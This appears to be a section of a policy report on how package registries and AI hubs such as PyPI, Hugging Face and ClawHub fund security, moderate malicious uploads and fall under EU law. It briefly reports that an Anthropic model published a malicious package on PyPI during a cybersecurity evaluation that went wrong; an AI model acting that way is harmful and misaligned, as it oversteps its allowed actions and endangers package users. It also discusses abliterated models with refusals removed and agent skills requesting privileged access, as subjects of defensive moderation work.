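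Security companies look for malware in package registries at their own expense, because they sell protection and a discovery is good publicity. But they choose what to examine, so nobody has to check an obscure package that none of their customers use.

Amazon Web Services first paid for Fiedler's post, through a one-year contribution of $144,000 that also covered other improvements to PyPI (Durbin, 2023, *Announcing the PyPI Safety & Security Engineer role*). With only a year of funding, the Python Software Foundation had to look for new money almost immediately. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, now supports the post, according to Fiedler in *The Python Package Index has Completed its Second Audit*. Alpha-Omega's backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, according to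 the Linux Foundation.

On these figures, keeping one person on duty around the clock would cost a registry roughly $720,000 a year. A week has 168 hours, so the work takes more than four full-time jobs, or about five allowing for holidays and illness, at $144,000 each. Willison (2025), in *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal*, puts the foundation's annual budget at under $6 million, so five such posts would take at least 12% of it.

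Funders can attach conditions. The Python Software Foundation gave up a $1.5 million US government grant for Python security because the agreement would have barred it from running programmes that promote diversity, equity and inclusion. It's FOSS's *After Rejecting US Government's Aid Over DEI* reports that Anthropic then promised the same amount over two years. The planned work includes tools that automatically review every upload to PyPI, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*.

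Anthropic's money is welcome, but PyPI has to be able to act against its donors. An Anthropic model published one of the malicious packages on PyPI during the cybersecurity evaluation that went wrong. There is no sign that PyPI treated the company leniently. A registry with several funders can more easily refuse a favour than one that depends on a single company.

Donors can also pay for outside scrutiny. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded PyPI's second security audit, in which the company Trail of Bits reported 14 findings. The most serious flaw let any member of an organisation on PyPI invite a new owner, who would then control its projects. Fiedler fixed that flaw first. PyPI left two lesser problems open because they would take a lot of work to fix.

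Other registries have similar finances. *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes registries as running on donated infrastructure, small paid teams and volunteers. In Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters*, co-founder Michael Winser argues that this funding does not match the security people now expect. Several registries have formed a working group, and OpenSSF wants companies that use registries commercially to become paying customers. The group does not prescribe a single funding model, according to Sonatype's *Walking the Walk on Package Registry Sustainability*.

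Charging heavy users seems fair, since much of the traffic comes from company build systems that repeat the same downloads. Hugging Face already sells paid plans and Microsoft owns npm through GitHub, so neither can claim to lack money as PyPI can. It is unknown how many people OpenClaw pays to moderate ClawHub.

### How much reviewing ClawHub's users do

Community review would cost a hub very little if it worked. Xiong and Zhang looked for signs of it on ClawHub in June 2026 and found that 77.86% of 65,175 skills had no stars or comments, and only 1.72% had a comment. Yet 85.06% of the 64,324 skills they could read showed signs of asking for privileged access. Of the readable skills, 58% included shell commands, 57% included network access, and under 2% included destructive actions such as deleting files.

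Nearly all of these signs are matches with words in the text. Only 450 of about 154,000 came from a field where authors declare what their skill needs, so a reviewer has to work out what a skill can do from its prose.

A careful user may read one of these skills and say nothing, so the lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody read them. But silent reading doesn't help the next user. A star is also poor evidence that anyone read a skill, since people can give one without opening the files.

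The few comments did tend to go to the skills that most needed them. Skills with a comment matched an average of 2.92 of the twelve kinds of power that Xiong and Zhang looked for, compared with 2.32 for skills with no feedback. But 42,160 skills had at least one sign of privileged access and no visible feedback.

ClawHub could not substitute popularity for review. Xiong and Zhang checked whether seven simple features, including downloads, stars and number of versions, were linked to a skill still being listed in July. No link persisted when they changed the period or group of skills. Among skills published before 20 March, those with more downloads and stars were more likely to have disappeared. The data do not show whether moderators or the skills' authors removed them.

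Paid staff could not have kept up by reading everything either. At least 26,229 of the skills date from March 2026 alone. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken about 4,400 hours, or a month's work for 26 people.

A hub could make community review more useful by asking reviewers smaller questions. It could show a reader the one paragraph a scanner flagged and ask whether the skill's purpose explains it. Readers who often agree with staff decisions could get harder questions and, later, some of the trust PyPI gives its best reporters. The hub would have to keep mixing in cases with known answers, because attackers could join as reviewers.

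### Outside oversight after ClawHub withdrew its archive

ClawHub's skill files used to be in a public GitHub repository. Xiong and Zhang copied it in March, but it was inaccessible when they tried to update their copy in June, and still inaccessible on 19 July. Skill pages and the hub's data service also stopped providing users' comments, leaving only a count.

Because of the loss, Xiong and Zhang's audit of ClawHub's scanners covered only the 276 skills that still matched the March archive. With a current archive, they could have sampled from nearly the whole hub.

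Deleted comments may also have included warnings. A user's comment about a strange instruction in a skill helps later users only if they can see the comment. Deletion also prevents researchers from checking whether the hub acted on such warnings.

There may have been good reasons to withdraw this material. A public archive of every skill keeps the malicious ones available, and attackers can post harmful commands in comments. ClawHub could address both concerns by giving vetted researchers private access, as PyPI does with its old malware reports. It could also publish a log of removals that lists each skill's name, version, fingerprint and reason for removal, but not its contents.

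### The case for community rules

Pautsch and colleagues attribute part of the success of npm and PyPI to letting anyone publish and having clear processes for running the registries. Without these, they warn, agent hubs could become closed silos controlled by a few vendors, with spam, squatted names and unexplained removals. They suggest that community boards resolve disputes and that hubs keep logs of removals that outsiders can audit.

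Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) provides a more general argument for local control. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had long managed. In the ones that lasted, users helped make the rules, which suited local conditions. The monitors were users or answered to them, and penalties started small. On a hub, working penetration testers could similarly judge better than a general moderator whether an attack tool has a normal use.

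However, Ostrom's successful communities also had clear boundaries, so members knew who was entitled to use the resource. A hub with free accounts has no such boundary, because someone who breaks its rules can return an hour later under another name.

Trust within a community can also be earned dishonestly. Over about two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan became a maintainer of xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and in 2024 added a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer from outside the project, discovered it while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower. Because the code was open, he could catch the attack before it reached most users.

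Some people want community rules mainly because they don't want one company to decide what everyone may use. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's objection to AI companies' refusals also applies to hubs. People worry about this because Hugging Face, for example, removed singing Xi Jinping models but left up similar models of Joe Biden. But an uploader who disagrees with one hub can usually move to another, so a hub's removal of a model restricts people less than a law against it would.

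A harder problem is that an upload may harm people outside the community. The users who preserved deepfake models from Civitai had most of what supporters of community rules look for, including organisation and shared technical knowledge, but the women in the pictures had no say. A hub that lets its users write the rules for such models should therefore also give a say to the people the models affect, for example through seats on the board that hears disputes.

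### The case for a central operator

The main argument for central enforcement is speed. A community may need days to discuss a case, while PyPI can block installs of a package with one action. Nicholas Zakas wants npm itself to look for unusual releases for a similar reason. npm receives every release as it is published, when a maintainer may be asleep.

An operator can be consistent because the same staff can apply the same rule to every upload. An author or victim also knows whom to complain to. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024) studies Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai and concludes that such platforms could act as careful, fair and proportionate access points for regulation. It describes the task as unusually difficult because a model can both contain content, as a book does, and work as an open-ended tool.

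Central control makes consistent enforcement possible but does not guarantee it. Hugging Face removed one abliterated version of GLM-5.3 but kept a similar one, without explaining why. Outsiders cannot hold it to a standard it does not publish. PyPI reports how quickly it handles malware despite having far less money than npm or Hugging Face, so limited resources do not explain why the other two do not report similar figures.

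Gorwa and Veale identify four ways in which these platforms respond to pressure: licences that restrict use, limits on access, automated moderation and open development of policies. Licences require little work from the hub, but they depend on the model's owner acting against anyone who breaks them, which an anonymous uploader of a deepfake LoRA is unlikely to do. Developing policies openly can give a central operator some of the legitimacy of community rules.

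An early enforcement case on Hugging Face came in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. Users argued about it on the model's page, where people could read both sides. Hugging Face made the decision, first limiting access and then blocking downloads.

PyPI has divided the work in a similar way for years. Python's developers debated PEP 541 in public, and PyPI's administrators apply it. A model or agent hub could extend this division to the cases that people disagree about:

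| Upload | Who writes the rule | Who acts first | Who hears the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential stealer | Operator | Staff, or trusted reporters through quarantine | A second staff member |
| Hijacked project | Operator | Staff or any maintainer | Staff, after checking who owns the account |
| Dual-use attack skill | Operator, after public consultation | Staff, who can hide it from agents' searches | A panel that includes security testers |
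| Sexual model of a real person | Operator, with advice from victims' groups | Staff | A second staff member, who asks for proof of consent |
| Strong abliterated model | Operator, after public consultation | Staff, who can restrict access | An outside panel that publishes its reasons |

A hub can remove malware without debating each case publicly, because almost nobody defends it. The hub should reserve an outside panel for models whose removal would affect many users or set a precedent, because a panel would be too slow and costly for thousands of minor disputes.

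### Sharing reporters, records and standards

Trusted reporters, who can already trigger quarantine on PyPI, bring outside knowledge into a central system. A hub that gives outsiders this power should publish how it chooses them, how accurate their reports have been and when it will remove them. It should also require security companies to disclose any product they sell that competes with, or protects against, the upload they report.

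**Shared malware records** let one hub's work protect others. The Python Software Foundation plans to build a dataset of known malware and use it to design new review tools. It expects the methods to work for other registries. AI hubs could contribute malicious pickles and skills to the same effort. The text of a malicious skill is small enough to share easily, but a public collection would give attackers examples to copy, so researchers should have to apply for access.

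A hub can also measure itself against a common standard. In February 2024, an OpenSSF working group and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Principles for Package Repository Security*. It sorts security measures into levels, from 0 (little security) to 3 (advanced security), and covers logins, permissions, general features and command-line tools. At level 1, a registry supports a second login factor and gives researchers a way to report vulnerabilities. At level 2, it also requires the second factor for maintainers of critical packages, and at level 3 it requires it for all maintainers.

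By that measure, Hugging Face's login security is at about level 1, because it offers two-factor authentication but lets only organisations on paid plans require it of their members. The levels were written for packages and don't cover a skill's instructions or a model's behaviour, so a version for AI hubs would need its own measures, such as checking conversation templates and testing the most popular models.

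A **neutral marketplace** could go further by giving users one place to find skills or models from many hubs. Pautsch and colleagues have built a prototype, AgentHub, with a standard description for each agent and a log that records when someone withdraws it and why. Nobody can edit old entries, and searches leave out withdrawn agents by default. If ClawHub and skills.sh both used such a log, a removal from one could protect users of the other within minutes.

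A wrong removal would spread just as quickly. Pautsch and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to withdraw an agent across several services. A cautious design would let a confirmed malware record block installation everywhere, while each hub makes its own decisions about sexual or political content.

A marketplace with a neutral owner needs no less enforcement than one run by a vendor. The Eclipse Foundation runs Open VSX, a vendor-neutral alternative to Microsoft's marketplace for code editor extensions. In October 2025, malware called GlassWorm got into extensions there too. Someone still has to pay for reviewers, and a foundation may find that harder than Microsoft does.

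### Pressure from payment companies, owners and foundations

Payment companies can change a hub's rules faster than its users can. Pressure from processors led Civitai to ban models of real people in May 2025, years after complaints began, though a card processor still stopped serving the site that month. The pressure reduced harm to women who had no other influence over Civitai, but a payment company has no duty to hear from uploaders or explain its decisions. It also cannot pressure a hub that takes no payments, which may explain why copies of the banned models moved to free accounts elsewhere.

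Nvidia will soon have more direct influence over Hugging Face. It expects to complete its purchase of the company in the first half of 2027, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's hardware. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says it will remain an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia, according to DW. Last year, Hugging Face reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to protect its independence (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*).

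These promises cover access and hardware, but not who will decide on removals. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models, so its staff could be judging both its own models and its competitors'. Nvidia also makes SkillSpector, one of the scanners that ClawHub uses. Outsiders would find it hard to notice if a rival's model got a slightly stricter review or a lower ranking.

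Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reports that analysts were split, with some expecting more resources for open-source AI. npm's history partly supports that expectation, because GitHub has paid for extensive security changes since buying it. Hugging Face could reassure its users by publishing every removal of a popular model with a reason, and by sending disputes over Nvidia's own models to people outside the company.

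The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took over the format for agent skills on 22 October 2026. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) announced the transfer of the standard's name, logo, website and GitHub organisation. More than 70 agent platforms support the format, and people have installed skills nearly 280 million times. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals. According to Jones's *Agent Skills*, a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide it.

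The foundation controls the format but not the hubs, so it cannot delete a malicious skill from ClawHub. It could help every hub at once by improving the format. For example, it could stop authors from approving tools for their own skills, add a field for access to passwords, and define how an agent checks whether a hub has withdrawn a skill. So far, security guidance for people who write and install skills appears only in a proposed roadmap.

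### What EU law requires of a hub today

The Digital Services Act matters most to hubs at present. Since February 2024, it has applied to hosting services, which store information at their users' request. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it learns of it. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor uploads, so the Act does not force Hugging Face to scan three million models. Under Article 7, a host that scans voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its protection from liability just for doing so.

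Every host that serves people in the EU has to:

- explain its moderation rules in its terms and apply them fairly (Article 14);
- let anyone report illegal content electronically, and decide on reports carefully and promptly (Article 16);
- give uploaders specific reasons when it removes or demotes their content or suspends them (Article 17);
- tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety (Article 18).

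A host that also spreads uploads to the public is an online platform and, unless it is a small business, has further duties. It must give uploaders at least six months to complain, and it cannot leave the decision on a complaint to software alone (Article 20). It must give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, whom national authorities choose for their expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms (Article 22). It must warn, and then suspend, people who keep uploading plainly illegal content (Article 23). It must also send its reasons for each removal to a public database run by the European Commission (Article 24).

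Hugging Face appears to be such a platform, so the database should let outsiders compare its removals. That would help answer the complaint that the company treats similar models differently. npm probably has the same duties because it is part of Microsoft. The Python Software Foundation is probably small enough for the exemption, which matters because PyPI treats its moderation decisions as permanent. The Act also may not cover a free, donation-funded service at all, since it applies to services normally provided for payment.

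A catalogue such as skills.sh, which links to files on GitHub, is harder to classify because the Act is unclear about when a service that mainly provides links counts as a host. The strictest duties, including giving vetted researchers access to data, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face appears to be below that level, with 18 million registered users worldwide, although visitors without accounts also count. The right to data access would not have helped Xiong and Zhang when ClawHub's archive disappeared.

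The main dispute is over what makes a model illegal, which the Act leaves to other EU and national laws. The law on malware is fairly clear. A 2013 EU directive on cyberattacks requires countries to criminalise distributing programs designed mainly for such attacks, if the distributor intends that use. An abliterated model is harder to classify because it is a general tool, and lawyers could also argue over whether weights are a program. A label such as "built for offensive cybersecurity" would be evidence of purpose, but security testers could have written it too.

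Sexual deepfakes raise a similar question, because a law may forbid the picture without mentioning the model. The Act's definition of illegal content includes information that is illegal "in relation to an activity". That might cover a LoRA made only to produce illegal pictures of one woman, but is much less likely to cover a general image editor. In 2025 reporters sent Hugging Face the addresses of such LoRAs, and it left some online. If those files were illegal, Hugging Face risked losing its protection for them.

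The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers must also check the third-party components they build in, which could lead them to demand better records from registries.

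Under Recital 20 of the Act, open repositories and package managers are not responsible for packages merely because they host them, but a service that supplies software commercially can count as a distributor. Distributors must check that a product carries the required markings and stop supplying it if they have reason to think it is unsafe. Hugging Face sells services around free uploads, so it may or may not count as a distributor.

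The Act also creates lighter duties for open-source stewards, organisations that give lasting support to particular open-source products meant for commercial use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but don't face fines. The Python Software Foundation fits this description for the Python language. It is less clear whether it is also a steward for the packages on PyPI, because recital 19 counts hosting as support, while the definition requires support for specific products. It is equally uncertain whether model weights, or skills written only in prose, are software under the Act.

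The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI model or system and release it under their own name. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer who uploads a general-purpose model to somebody else's repository is its provider. Since August 2025, providers of such models have needed a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Distributors have duties too, mainly for high-risk uses, but the Act defines them as people who supply AI systems. A file of weights is a model and becomes a system only when someone adds the software to use it.

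The guidelines leave a gap for abliterated models. A person who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the change used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that, so the uploader probably has no duties as a provider, and neither does the hub. If the model is among the most capable, its original developer must assess and reduce serious risks, which may include planning for people who remove its refusals. But the developer cannot recall copies that others have already edited.

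Spaces are more likely to bring a hub within the AI Act because they are working applications. The user who builds a Space appears to be its provider, while Hugging Face supplies the computer it runs on. This distinction will affect who must comply with the ban on undressing systems that the European Parliament approved in June 2026. Hugging Face can argue that it only hosts other people's applications, since the Digital Services Act treats cloud computing as hosting. That argument weakens if its staff select, promote or help configure a particular Space.
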